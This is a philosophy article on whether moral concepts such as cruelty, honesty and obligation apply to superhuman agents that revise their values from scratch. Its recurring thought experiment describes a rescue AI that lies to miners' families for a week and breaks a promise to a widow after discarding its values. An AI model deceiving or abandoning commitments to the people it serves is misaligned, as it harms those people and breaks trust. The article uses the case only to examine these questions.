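# Whether moral concepts apply to superhuman agents that revise their values from scratch

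## The question and four ways a moral concept can apply

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. One of its older questions is whether morality holds for every being that can reason or only for creatures made like humans. The Scottish philosopher David Hume faced this question in 1740, while preparing the third volume of his *Treatise of Human Nature* for print, and wrote for advice to Francis Hutcheson, who taught moral philosophy at Glasgow. Both men thought moral judgements come from feeling. Hume's *Letter to Francis Hutcheson, March 16, 1740*, part of which Dorothy Coleman republished in 2007, includes a passage he had copied out because he feared it was too strong. In it, he claimed that a person who calls an action vicious means only that their nature makes them feel blame when they contemplate it.

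Hume then reluctantly concluded that morality concerns only human nature and human life. If reason settled what is right, the answer would be the same for all rational beings, but if feeling settles it, we can learn only from experience whether other kinds of beings share the feeling. Hume asked, "What experience have we with regard to superior beings?" He meant divine beings, and he supposed that they had given humans moral sentiments to guide how they live, as they had given them bodily sensations, without having either themselves.

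The present-day form of the question replaces the deity with a superhuman agent, one whose abilities to reason, plan and act far exceed those of any human. Such an agent revises its values from scratch if it replaces them without relying on any moral framework it inherited, either all at once or step by step until none of the original values remains. The question is whether words such as "right", "cruel", "owed" and "to blame" would still apply to it. Hume's deities never had human sentiments, but this agent began with something like human values and got rid of them, so we cannot settle the question by pointing out that it was always outside morality.

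Suppose that the agent inherited a prohibition on deceit, examined it, and dropped it. Later it also stopped classifying its statements as honest or dishonest. It now predicts what each sentence will lead a listener to believe and do, and it no longer needs the concept of honesty. While running the rescue after a mine collapse, the agent learns that nobody underground has survived. It bears the families no ill will, but for a week it tells them that the drilling crew can hear knocking, because hopeful families stay at home and keep the access road clear.

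Most people would call this a cruel lie. Whether they would be right, and what would follow if they were, depends on what it means for a moral concept to "apply".

### Judging, binding, guiding and holding to account

In one sense, a concept applies to an agent when other people can truly describe the agent with it. This is judging, and it does not require the agent to have the concept. A dinner guest can be tactless without any idea of tact, and may even be tactless for that reason. Similarly, the week of false news can be cruel although the agent has no concept of cruelty, because the families suffered and the agent knew they would and gave it no weight. If the agent's mind were so strange that we could no longer describe it as knowing things or giving them weight, the judgement would be in doubt, but not because the agent lacked the concept of cruelty.

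A moral concept binds an agent if the agent really has the obligation in question. A speed limit binds a driver who never saw the sign, so an agent can have an obligation without thinking about it. But an obligation may require that the agent have a reason to comply, and intuitions differ on this. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman describes asking his students about Martians who land on Earth. No human weapon can hurt the Martians, they do not care about humans at all, and they have no reason to refrain from harming us. Harman asked whether they morally ought to refrain.

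Harman reports three kinds of answer. Some students said no. Others said yes, then withdrew the answer when Harman reminded them that the Martians had no reason to hold back. A third group said yes and stood by it. They had taken "no reason" to mean no reason of self-interest, and could not see how the Martians might lack a moral reason. Harman uses the exchange to find out who is intuitively a moral relativist, someone who thinks acts are right or wrong only relative to a moral framework that the agent has strong reasons to follow. He gives no numbers, and the thought experiment cannot show which group is correct. It does show that the students could agree about what the Martians want and still disagree about whether a being can have a moral reason based on things it doesn't care about.

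Judging can remain possible even if the students who said no are right. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, argued that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a motive they already have or could reach from their existing motives by sound deliberation. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams held that if no amount of clear thinking would lead Owen from what he cares about to a wish to enlist, he has no reason to enlist, whatever his family believes. But Williams allowed that a speaker may call an unmoved person inconsiderate, cruel or selfish, though not irrational. On this view, the lie to the families could be cruel even though the agent had no reason to refrain from it.

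A moral concept guides an agent if the agent itself thinks in moral terms. Guiding can occur without binding: honour guides a man who fights a duel over an insult, whether or not he had any duty to fight. Intelligence alone does not secure it, at least if almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. Conforming to moral rules is not enough either. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, makes this point about artificial intelligence. Most of what people call AI ethics consists of principles that engineers impose on a system, and a system that follows them expresses its designers' ethics. Lu contrasts this with an AI's own ethics, which requires three capacities working together:

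- Moral reasoning is the ability to work out which principles one should live by, beyond drawing conclusions from principles that someone else supplied.
- Moral intentionality is intending to do what is right on the strength of principles one has reached oneself. A self-driving car that avoids pedestrians because of a programmed rule does not have it.
- Moral reflection is the ability to criticise one's own moral framework and revise it on finding an inconsistency. A military drone that learns in simulation to spare medics, because sparing them earns points, does not have it.

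Lu defends the threshold by analogy with board games. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its win to brute search and human-designed evaluation rules. When AlphaGo beat the best human players of Go, professionals began to study moves it had discovered, and it became natural to speak of insight. Lu likewise proposes to credit a system with its own ethics once its inner capacities explain its moral behaviour better than outside rules do. The test does not require consciousness. Lu answers the objection that a perfect mimic might pass by replying that scientists routinely infer inner capacities from behaviour without ruling out every imaginable mimic.

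The agent at the mine clearly reasons about its principles and revises them. But each of Lu's three conditions uses the word "moral", and Lu gives no test for telling a moral principle from any other rule of conduct. A scheme for managing listeners' beliefs might be the agent's new ethics, an alternative normative concept that plays the same role as ours but picks out different acts, or just a technique. Lu's denial that current language models reason morally is also open to question. Lu objects that they produce moral sentences by predicting the next token, which concerns how they work, but elsewhere the paper's criterion concerns what a system can do. Lu does take the radical case seriously, suggesting that a superintelligence might test alternative foundations and reformulate its own moral axioms, and that an ethics humans found incomprehensible would be a sign that superintelligence had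 arrived.

Finally, others may be able to hold an agent to account, by blaming it or demanding an answer that it owes them. Nobody would blame a small child for some cruel acts, so an act can be judged cruel without the agent being accountable for it. An agent guided by moral concepts may not be accountable either. Lu leaves open whether a system with its own ethics would be responsible for what it does. It might be, if the ability to deliberate and respond to criticism is enough for autonomy. If autonomy also requires a felt sense of freedom, Lu thinks that probably no AI qualifies. The families at the mine face a further difficulty, since Hume tied justice to a rough equality of power and they have no power over the agent.

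### Thin and thick concepts

Much also depends on which moral concept is at issue. "Right", "wrong", "good" and "ought" are thin concepts, which evaluate a thing while describing hardly anything about it. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), distinguished them from thick concepts, which evaluate and describe together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference: an act can be bad in any number of ways, but it can be selfish only if the agent gave some priority to themselves over others. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, counts "honest" and "cruel" among the thick words, and T. M. Scanlon quotes a list from Williams that includes "lie". Williams described thick concepts as action-guiding, because one that applies often gives someone a reason to act, and as guided by the world, because whether one applies depends on how things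 are. That is why "cruel lie" comes so readily to mind at the mine, where the facts of the case seem to settle most of the question of whether it applies.

The drawback of this close tie to the facts is that thick concepts belong to particular ways of life. "Chaste" has a point only within a certain kind of sexual morality, and "noble", in one of its senses, only within a culture of honour. John McDowell argued that an outsider who did not understand the evaluative outlook behind such a word could not learn to apply it to new cases as insiders do, because no neutral description picks out exactly the things they apply it to. McDowell's argument does not show that a superhuman agent would lose its grasp of "honest", since the agent could imagine the human outlook without sharing it, as historians do with past outlooks. The argument may raise a greater difficulty for humans, who would be outsiders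 to any thick concepts the agent developed and might be unable to learn to apply them as it does.

Williams thought an agent could lose a thick concept by reflecting on it. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society, homogeneous and unreflective, whose members use only thick concepts and know many things by using them. If a member asks whether it is right to go on this way, she needs a thin concept to ask the question, and Williams held that this kind of reflection tends to displace the traditional concepts. When she loses a concept, she also loses the knowledge she had by using it, so Williams concluded that "reflection can destroy knowledge". An agent that rebuilds all its values takes this kind of reflection to its limit.

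The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions the last step. People who give up a conviction may keep the concept but stop using it. Most atheists, for example, know what believers count as blasphemous. But atheists live among believers, which helps them retain the concept, and an agent left alone for long enough might lose it. Still, abandoning the prohibition on deceit is separate from losing the concept of honesty, and the agent in the example has done both.

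Suppose the agent declines to call its reports to the families dishonest. Does its refusal affect whether they were dishonest? Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. Critics answer that a person may agree that something is an overt sexual display but refuse to call it "lewd", because they reject the condemnation that the word carries. Foot's defenders reply that dried plums are still prunes even if someone refuses to use the word "prune". By the same logic, the agent's refusal does not change whether its reports were dishonest.

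The same reasoning would let a Victorian moralist insist that "unchaste" is true of a woman who has rejected all of Victorian sexual morality. Those who want to call the agent "dishonest" but not call the woman "unchaste" have to show that the outlook behind honesty, unlike the one behind chastity, deserves to survive. Otherwise they must treat the evaluation as something speakers usually convey with the word, not as part of its meaning. Both descriptions could then be true without condemning anyone.

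Thin concepts seem more likely than thick ones to carry over to superhuman agents, because they have so little local descriptive content. An agent deciding what to value from now on seems to need at least some counterpart of "ought". Many philosophers think that nobody can grasp a thick concept without already having thin ones, but some hold that thin concepts depend on thick ones. If they do, an agent that has lost its thick concepts may no longer have its thin ones intact.

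### The main positions in metaethics

Philosophers also disagree about what a speaker is doing in calling anything wrong. Take the sentence "It was wrong to deceive the families."

Moral realists hold that moral sentences state facts, that some of them are true, and that their truth does not depend on what anyone believes or wants. Naturalist realists add that moral facts are natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes natural facts, with some reservations, as the kind we learn about through scientific methods. A standard example of naturalism is the theory that goodness is simply pleasure. Many naturalists compare such identities to the identity of water with H2O, which chemists had to discover and could not have learned from the meaning of the word "water".

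Non-naturalist realists deny that moral properties are identical or reducible to natural ones. The classic source is G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*. Moore observed that, for any natural property, a competent speaker can grant that a thing has it and still wonder whether the thing is good. More recent non-naturalists include Russ Shafer-Landau, David Enoch and Derek Parfit.

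Constructivists believe that there are moral truths, but that these depend on some practical standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes them as holding that moral truths consist in what agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from Sharon Street's version, in which a normative claim (a claim about what ought to be done, believed or valued) is true if it follows from the practical point of view, the standpoint of a creature that values things.

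Constitutivists hold that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Luca Ferrero, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), uses chess to explain this. A player who carelessly allows checkmate is playing badly, but someone who moves a rook along a diagonal has stopped playing chess. People can give up chess, but Christine Korsgaard, the best-known constitutivist, argues that no one can give up acting. Constitutivism overlaps with constructivism, and Ferrero counts work by Street as a variety of constitutivism.

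Expressivists think that the sentence about the families expresses a state of mind more like disapproval or a plan than a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* defines the view as one about meaning, according to which understanding a moral claim means understanding which attitude it expresses. Some expressivists still allow speakers to call moral claims true, though calling a claim true in this minimal sense adds little to making it. Coleman attributes a precursor of the view to Hume and Hutcheson.

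Error theorists agree with realists that someone who makes a moral claim is trying to state a fact, but they think the attempt fails because there are no moral facts. J. L. Mackie, who gave the view its standard defence in 1977, argued that objective moral properties would have to be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. Error theorists and traditional expressivists agree that there are no moral facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* points out, but they disagree about whether ordinary speakers are therefore making a mistake.

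## Can an agent discard all its values and start again?

By hypothesis, the agent at the mine has revised its values from scratch, but it is hard to explain how it could do so. An agent that gives up one value for a better one must have some idea of what makes a value better, and if it has set everything aside, it is unclear where that idea could come from.

### The regress argument

The difficulty takes the form of a regress:

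1. To replace a value for a reason, an agent must judge the replacement better in some respect, so it needs a standard of what is better.
2. The agent must accept this standard. One that it did not accept would give it no more reason to change than a stranger's taste in music would.
3. A standard for choosing values is itself one of the things the agent accepts about what matters, so an agent that sets aside everything of this kind sets the standard aside too.
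4. If the agent now wants a reason to take the standard back, or to adopt a different one, it needs a further standard, and the same steps apply to that one.

An agent that tries to discard all its values can either pick new ones without a reason or choose them by a standard it has kept.

This argument doesn't show that the agent must keep a moral standard. It might keep only a preference for consistency or simplicity and still revise its values from scratch, since that only requires it to do without an inherited moral framework. The agent could even change completely by picking its new values at random, but then it would have no grounds for thinking them better than the old ones.

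A standard for choosing values can meet its own criterion, but rival standards can too, so this gives the agent no reason to choose one over another. For example, "adopt the simplest values" meets its own criterion because it is a fairly simple principle. "Keep whatever your makers gave you" also does if the agent's makers gave it that principle.

A moral realist might reject the second step and say that a sufficiently clear mind would see which values are correct, whatever it accepted beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) gives a reason to doubt this. A mind is a physical system, and when an argument convinces it, something physical happens, such as a transistor switching to +3 volts. Yudkowsky imagines a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under that transistor, who sets it to −3 volts at the crucial moment, so that this mind rejects the same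 argument. Whether an argument persuades therefore depends on the mind as well as on the argument. Yudkowsky adds that removing every assumption from a mind would leave "a rock", not an ideally impartial philosopher.

Yudkowsky also offers a counting argument, which is less convincing than the grey man. He points out that there are so many possible minds that any claim about all of them has an enormous number of chances to be false. But the claim that every mind that fits in a trillion bits also fits in two trillion has just as many chances to be false, and it is true. A realist can answer the grey man argument by saying that a mind sabotaged in this way has not really considered anything. Even if that is right, a mind can see moral truths only if it is already disposed to respond to them, so an agent that discarded this disposition along with everything else would not see any. When a commenter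 suggested letting an AI work out which humans are right about ethics, Yudkowsky asked what code would run while it made that judgement, and where the code would come from. He allows that an AI could review its own code, but says the reviewer would still be the mind that its programmers built.

An older puzzle helps show where the regress stops. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a short proof. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A). Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). So the two sides are equal to each other (Z). The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he has to accept Z. Achilles adds a premise (C), which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C too, but asks the same question again. Achilles then needs a premise D, a premise E,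 and so on without end.

In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise keeps accepting premises but never draws the conclusion. Similarly, an agent could accept that its values conflict, that it ought to replace conflicting values, and that this principle covers the present case, and still replace nothing. It needs a disposition to act on such principles, since accepting another one would leave it in the same position. This makes a complete revision harder to verify, because an agent could reject every value it can state and still act on one it has never stated. Even an agent that could rewrite its own structure at will would have to use some of its dispositions to replace the others.

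*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) uses Carroll's dialogue to illustrate that some possible minds do not accept *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B". Such minds might not last long. A mind that wants to live and knows that a drink is poisoned, but concludes that it should drink it, will soon die. A superhuman agent that can plan must therefore have kept some rules of inference. But this kind of selection favours minds that are good at getting what they want, whether or not they want justice.

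### Replacing values one at a time

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can never dock and start again with the best materials, but they can replace any plank while standing on the others. Neurath was writing about science. If the comparison also holds for values, an agent could eventually replace all of its values, but it could not have a reason for replacing them all at once.

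Suppose a rescue agent starts with three values: it does not deceive people, it spares them distress, and it keeps its promises. It has one rule for revising them: if a value keeps getting in the way of the others, the agent replaces it with one that does not.

Telling families the truth often distresses them, so the agent replaces its ban on deceit with the aim of giving people whatever beliefs keep them calm. It then finds that its promises to report all news immediately make people less calm, so it replaces promise-keeping with sticking to the rescue schedule. Comforting relatives takes workers away from the drill and interferes with the schedule, so the agent replaces sparing people distress with keeping the site clear. Only the rule remains from the original four. The agent then notices that frequent revisions upset the schedule, so it adopts a new rule of reviewing its values once a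 year and keeping whichever set gets rescues finished soonest.

The agent now has none of its original values, and it would readily tell the families at the mine that the drilling crew can hear knocking. Yet it had a reason for every change, because each time it replaced one value, it still held the other three, and they supported the replacement.

Suppose that it drops the three original values and the rule all at once. It can list candidates to replace them, such as the values it has just dropped, the ones about schedules and clear sites, or the aim of sorting gravel by colour. It can predict in detail what it would do under each. But it no longer prefers any outcome to any other, so the predictions do not help it choose, and greater intelligence would only give it better predictions. If it takes the simplest set, it has kept a preference for simplicity. If it lets a random number decide,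 it can't call the result an improvement. It is not even clear why it would generate a random number, since it has no aim that this would serve, and it might do nothing at all.

The gradual route gives the agent a reason for each change, but those reasons do not determine which values it ends up with. When the ban on deceit conflicted with sparing people distress, the agent could have kept the ban and become blunt. The rule did not settle which value to drop, so small accidents early on could have led to very different values at the end. Each set of values supported only the next change, and the agent would not have approved of the final set if it had seen it at the start. This leaves open whether there is enough continuity for moral change. An agent with reasons to protect its present goals might also refuse to take the first step.

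It is also debatable whether the agent started from scratch, even though it kept none of its inherited values. It relied on those values to choose the first replacements, and on those replacements to choose later ones, so it would not have its new values without the inherited ones.

Engineers might try to build an agent that revises itself in this way. In a design called a free agent, the agent learns a model of the world, which is like a map of possible situations connected by the actions that lead from one to another. An evaluation gives each situation a number, and the agent tends to move towards situations with higher numbers. The agent also has a mental workspace, where it learns to store, compare and combine information, as people do when they add two numbers in their heads. The designer chooses the first evaluation, but from time to time the agent reasons in its workspace about what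 is worth doing and changes the evaluation, so it may come to value things that the designer never thought of. "Free" refers only to the agent's thinking, so a chatbot that can answer only yes or no could be a free agent.

The regress argument applies to this design as well. Each new evaluation depends on the previous one, on what the agent knows and on how it has learned to reason. The agent may also conclude that something is valuable without acting on that conclusion. A designer could close this gap by installing a mechanism that detects when the agent's actions do not match its beliefs about value and overwrites the habit responsible. A robot that has come to believe that yellow is the most important colour would catch itself reaching for red shoes and from then on choose yellow ones. But this mechanism comes from the designer rather than the agent's own learning, so the free agent still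 depends on at least one thing it did not choose.

One objection is that the design only replaces the problem of choosing good values with the problem of choosing a good process for learning them. Supporters could respond by giving many free agents different first evaluations and surroundings and testing how far their values converge. If the agents ended up with very different values, that would suggest that the starting values matter a great deal. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) warns that even successfully built artificial moral agents might not share human values, especially if they were autonomous.

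### When a better model of the world takes a goal away

An agent may also have to revise a value it was happy with. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world, which he calls their ontology. If such an agent replaces its model with a better one, the new model may not contain the things its goal refers to.

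De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent moves to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, or at all. The agent can then no longer tell which states of the world its goal favours, even though it has not changed its mind about temperature. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensations would avoid the problem, since these stay the same when the model changes, but De Blanc rejects this because the people who build agents usually want something to happen in the world, and a signal inside the agent is only a proxy for it.

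His own method is to translate the goal. Let U be the agent's utility function, which gives each state of the old model a number for how desirable it is. Let φ be a mapping that takes each state s of the new model to the states t of the old model that it might correspond to, with a probability for each. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts:

V(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t), summed over all old states t.

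The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc wants the two models to simulate each other as well as possible. The agent should be able to translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what an action would do, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction that the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent's sensors will show. De Blanc measures the disagreements with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the mappings that minimize the total.

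De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple search program ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. The mapping matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal gave the right-hand end a value of 1 and every other place 0, as most people would expect.

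This was an easy case, because the agent wanted to be at a place that is clearly identifiable in both models. If it had wanted to stand at the second place from the left, the same mapping would have given the second place in the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, so a goal that only one place satisfied would have become one that another place half satisfies. De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That is true of most places, but by his figures the middle of the five-place corridor has only a 28 per cent chance of coming back as itself.

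De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. He presents it as a starting point and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

Moral values could face the same kind of crisis. "Do not deceive people" refers to people and to what they believe. If a superhuman agent's best model of the world contained neither, the agent could keep this value only by translating it into the new model's terms, and the value itself does not determine which translation is right. De Blanc's method matches states that respond similarly to the agent's actions and look similar to its sensors. By that test, a person in pain and a machine that perfectly imitated one would have the same counterpart in the new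 model, even if only the person suffered. An agent that wanted to treat them differently would need another standard for translating its values, one it already held before the crisis.

### What Nietzsche's revaluation keeps

Friedrich Nietzsche's "revaluation of all values" is the best-known plan for replacing a whole morality. Nietzsche thought that Europeans had lost their faith in Christianity but kept its morality without asking whether it was good for them. Leach (2017), in *Nietzsche and Moral Inquiry*, discusses a passage in which Nietzsche accuses "the English", and George Eliot in particular, of believing that they know good and evil by intuition and so no longer need God to guarantee morality. Leach reads Nietzsche as saying that Christian values had become so familiar that people mistook them for knowledge. An agent revising its values might make the same mistake if it discarded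 the inherited justification for a value but kept the value because it had come to seem obvious.

Thomas Brobjer (2024), in *Nietzsche's Revaluation of All Values*, distinguishes four readings of how much Nietzsche wanted to discard. On the utopian reading, which he thinks is probably the most common, Nietzsche wanted to replace both ancient and Christian values with something fundamentally new. On the critical reading, he wanted to examine and diagnose existing values without offering replacements. On the reversal reading, he wanted people to rank low what they now rank high, and vice versa. Brobjer defends a fourth reading, on which there are two opposed systems of value, one that affirms life and one that denies it, and Nietzsche wanted Europe to change from the second to the first.

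Only the utopian reading comes close to a revision from scratch, and Brobjer gives good reasons to doubt that reading. Nietzsche believed that one revaluation had already happened, when Christianity displaced the values of antiquity, and that an attempt to undo it in the Renaissance had failed. He named Roman, Renaissance and Icelandic examples of the values he admired. Someone who wanted values without precedent would have little use for this history. Brobjer does not think Nietzsche wanted to copy the Greeks, and he allows that some of the values would be new, but they would belong to a kind people already knew.

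On all the other readings, Nietzsche keeps a standard. Walter Kaufmann, who took the revaluation to be a critique, thought Nietzsche had found that our morality is immoral by its own standards. A critic who argues this way has to use those standards. The reversal reading also requires a standard because, as Brobjer observes, the opposite of a value is rarely obvious without some other measure. The opposite of honesty might be lying, discretion, or not caring what other people believe.

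Brobjer thinks Nietzsche's standard was the affirmation of life. E. E. Sleinis, who wrote a book about whether anyone can revalue all values without relying on values, thought it was power, and that Nietzsche's higher-order values were those that invigorate and enrich life. Brobjer finds Sleinis's analysis too remote from what Nietzsche wrote, but both describe a thinker who kept some standard. Nietzsche also tried to explain why some people reject his standard. He wrote that an age of declining life needs the virtues of decline and hates whatever comes from an abundance of strength. A pessimist could reply that calling such an age "declining" already judges it by the standard in dispute.

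### Lewis's Conditioners

C. S. Lewis, in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), used a version of the regress argument to defend traditional morality. He believed that the world's moral traditions share a core, which he called the Tao. He imagined an "Innovator" who regards the old praise of dying for others as mere sentiment and looks for a more solid basis. If the Innovator says that such deaths are useful to the community, a listener can ask why he should be the one to die. Reasoning from facts alone cannot answer him, because "this will preserve society" leads to "do this" only if society ought to be preserved. The Innovator may then appeal to an instinct to preserve the species. But instincts conflict, and he needs a standard that is not one of them to decide which to obey. Lewis concluded that an Innovator who "had really started from scratch" could have made no progress towards the idea that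 anyone should die for the community.

Lewis's argument is strong up to this point. But he also held that the Tao is the only source of value judgements, so anyone who keeps part of it has no right to reject the rest. The regress argument does not support this, because it shows only that a reformer needs some standard, and the values he keeps can give him a reason to reject others. Lewis himself approved of such reform by people brought up within the tradition, and compared them to a poet changing a language he loves. He also claimed that the human mind can no more invent a new value than imagine a new primary colour. Even if this is true of humans, it would not restrict a superhuman agent, just as an animal with different eyes may see colours that humans cannot imagine.

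Lewis then turned to people who accept that they have no basis for their values and no longer want one. He supposed that science will one day let a small group, the Conditioners, decide what all later generations value. They can produce any conscience they like in other people, and they regard the old morality as one more natural process under their control. Lewis did not think they would be bad men. He wrote that "'Good' and 'bad', applied to them, are words without content", because these words would from then on get their content from the Conditioners.

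The sentence combines two claims, that moral concepts cannot guide the Conditioners and that nobody can use moral concepts to judge them. Lewis argued at length for the first. He reasoned that the Conditioners know how to produce a dozen ideas of good and have to choose between them, so no idea of good can help them choose. He wrote, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge."

Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, replies that people can use their values to judge those same values. Suppose we could make ourselves stop loving joy and start loving rocks and cruelty. We could conclude that we should not, because it would lead us to create a world of rocks and cruelty, which we don't want. We would be using our love of joy to decide whether to keep it, but Carlsmith sees no confusion in this as long as we do not imagine that someone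 else is deciding. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her children does not stop loving them when she learns that the pill exists, and that love may be why she doesn't take it.

This is a good answer to Lewis, who inferred too quickly that having the power to change a value means losing it. The Conditioners can rely on some of their values while they examine the others. But Carlsmith's answer works only for agents that still care about something, and it works equally well whatever they care about, since an agent that wanted only paperclips would decide by the same method to keep wanting them. Carlsmith accepts that if there are no objective values, we have to be our own final guide.

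Lewis expected the Conditioners to fall back on impulse. Once they have explained away every claim that something is good, they still have their wants, because wanting something involves no claim that it is good. They could then choose between impulses only by strength, and their motives would come from such things as heredity, digestion and the weather. Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, objects that even the strength of an impulse depends on motives a person already has, so someone who follows the strongest impulse is not acting without values. He considers a man who likes chocolate and wishes he did not. If the man could remove the liking, Jordan thinks he should decide whether to do so using everything he knows about himself and the world, including why he likes chocolate and what part it has played in his life. That advice would protect him from acting on a whim, but the facts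 about chocolate do not determine which of his two desires he should act on. Jordan concedes that everything that follows from such a change would depend on the person's state of mind when he decided to make it.

Lewis's second claim, that "good" and "bad" have no content when applied to the Conditioners, is much weaker. The Conditioners can decide what later people will mean by these words, but not what Lewis meant by them in 1943. If a future parliament redefined the metre as the length we call a foot, its citizens could truly say that Mount Everest is about 29,000 metres high. Our statement that it is about 8,850 metres high would still be true, because we use "metre" in its present sense. Similarly, if the Conditioners tortured people for amusement and taught everyone to call it "good", we could still say, in our present sense of the words, that they were cruel and that what they did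 was bad.

Lewis had a special reason to accept this reply, because he thought the Tao was objectively valid. Carlsmith makes a related point about Lewis's claim that treating things as raw material turns them into mere raw material. If the beauty of trees is objective, they stay beautiful when the logger stops noticing it. By the same reasoning, if morality is objective, the Conditioners would still be bad after they stopped believing in it. People who reject objective morality can make the reply too. According to expressivists, calling the Conditioners bad expresses disapproval of them, which the Conditioners don't need to share. Error theorists would deny that the Conditioners are bad, but they would say the same of everyone else.

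The reply assumes that the content of our moral words does not depend on what people will think later. If by "good" we mean whatever humanity would approve of after full reflection, the Conditioners might change what is good in our sense by changing what humanity would approve of. To prevent this, we would have to mean humanity as it is now, before the conditioning. Even people born afterwards could then learn the old meaning from old books and use it to judge the Conditioners. If the Conditioners had destroyed the books, the judgement would still be true, but nobody could make it.

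## Is an agent bound by a morality it has discarded?

Even if we can correctly call the Conditioners bad, they may not have been obligated to act differently. They had discarded the morality that prohibited what they did, and philosophers disagree about whether a morality still binds someone who has discarded it.

Suppose that during the rescue at the mine, the agent sincerely promises a widow that it will fetch her husband's watch from the tunnel before it seals the shaft. A few days later it revises its values and stops caring about promises. It then seals the shaft with the watch still below, because fetching it would take ten minutes and serve none of the agent's aims. The agent loses nothing it cares about by breaking its word, since the widow cannot punish it, nobody else knows about the promise, and it does not need anyone to trust it in future. Ought it to have fetched the watch,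 and did it have any reason to?

### Obligations that do not depend on the agent's aims

Non-naturalist realists such as David Enoch and Derek Parfit can answer yes to both questions regardless of what the agent wants. Parfit held that everyone has reason to care about certain things, whatever they desire. Someone who doesn't care about them is making a mistake, much like someone who ignores evidence. If keeping one's word to a grieving woman is one of these things, the agent is mistaken not to care about it, even though revising its values has stopped it from noticing the mistake.

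Our reactions to people who stop caring support this view. Suppose a man borrows money and then takes a pill that stops him caring about his debts. He still owes the money, and if he took the pill to get out of paying, most of us would think worse of him. The agent's revision seems similar, because it changed what the agent cares about, but the agent had still made a promise and the widow was still relying on it.

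Parfit also defended realism by arguing that nothing would matter if there were no objective normative truths. Peter Railton and Allan Gibbard, two of the philosophers he criticised, replied in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016) that some things would still matter if their own theories were true. But even if nothing would matter without objective normative truths, that would only give us a reason to hope that realism is true.

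Christine Korsgaard objects that realists can't explain why moral facts have authority. Suppose it is simply a fact that breaking the promise is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wants to know why the agent must take account of this fact when deciding what to do, not only how it could move the agent, which is a question for psychology. Russ Shafer-Landau, a realist, accepts that there will not be "any illuminating explanation" of why certain facts are reasons.

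This admission is less damaging than it sounds, because every theory of reasons seems to leave something unexplained. For example, someone who thinks reasons come from desires has to say why wanting a thing gives anyone a reason to get it, and the answer may be that it just does.

A greater difficulty is that realism leaves open which obligations exist. An obligation can hold regardless of an agent's aims and still not apply to every agent. A realist could hold that promises create obligations only between beings that need to rely on each other. It might then be an objective fact that the agent, which needs nobody, owes the widow nothing.

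### Foot on etiquette and the human form of life

The example of the debtor also proves less than it seems to. Kant called an imperative hypothetical if it depends on something the person wants, and categorical if it does not. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, we withdraw the advice on learning that he isn't going where we thought, but we don't withdraw the claim that he should keep a promise on learning that he would rather break it. Many philosophers have concluded that moral requirements are categorical.

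Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), accepted the contrast but pointed out that etiquette works the same way. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who think it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not take it back when he hears that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks. Yet few people would say that the member therefore has a reason to obey. Similarly, the rule about debts still applies to the man who took the pill, but this does not show that he has a reason to pay.

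On this view, the agent morally ought to have fetched the watch, but it may have had no reason to. Foot wrote that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She thought that irrational people defeat their own purposes, and the agent has not defeated its own, so it need not be irrational either.

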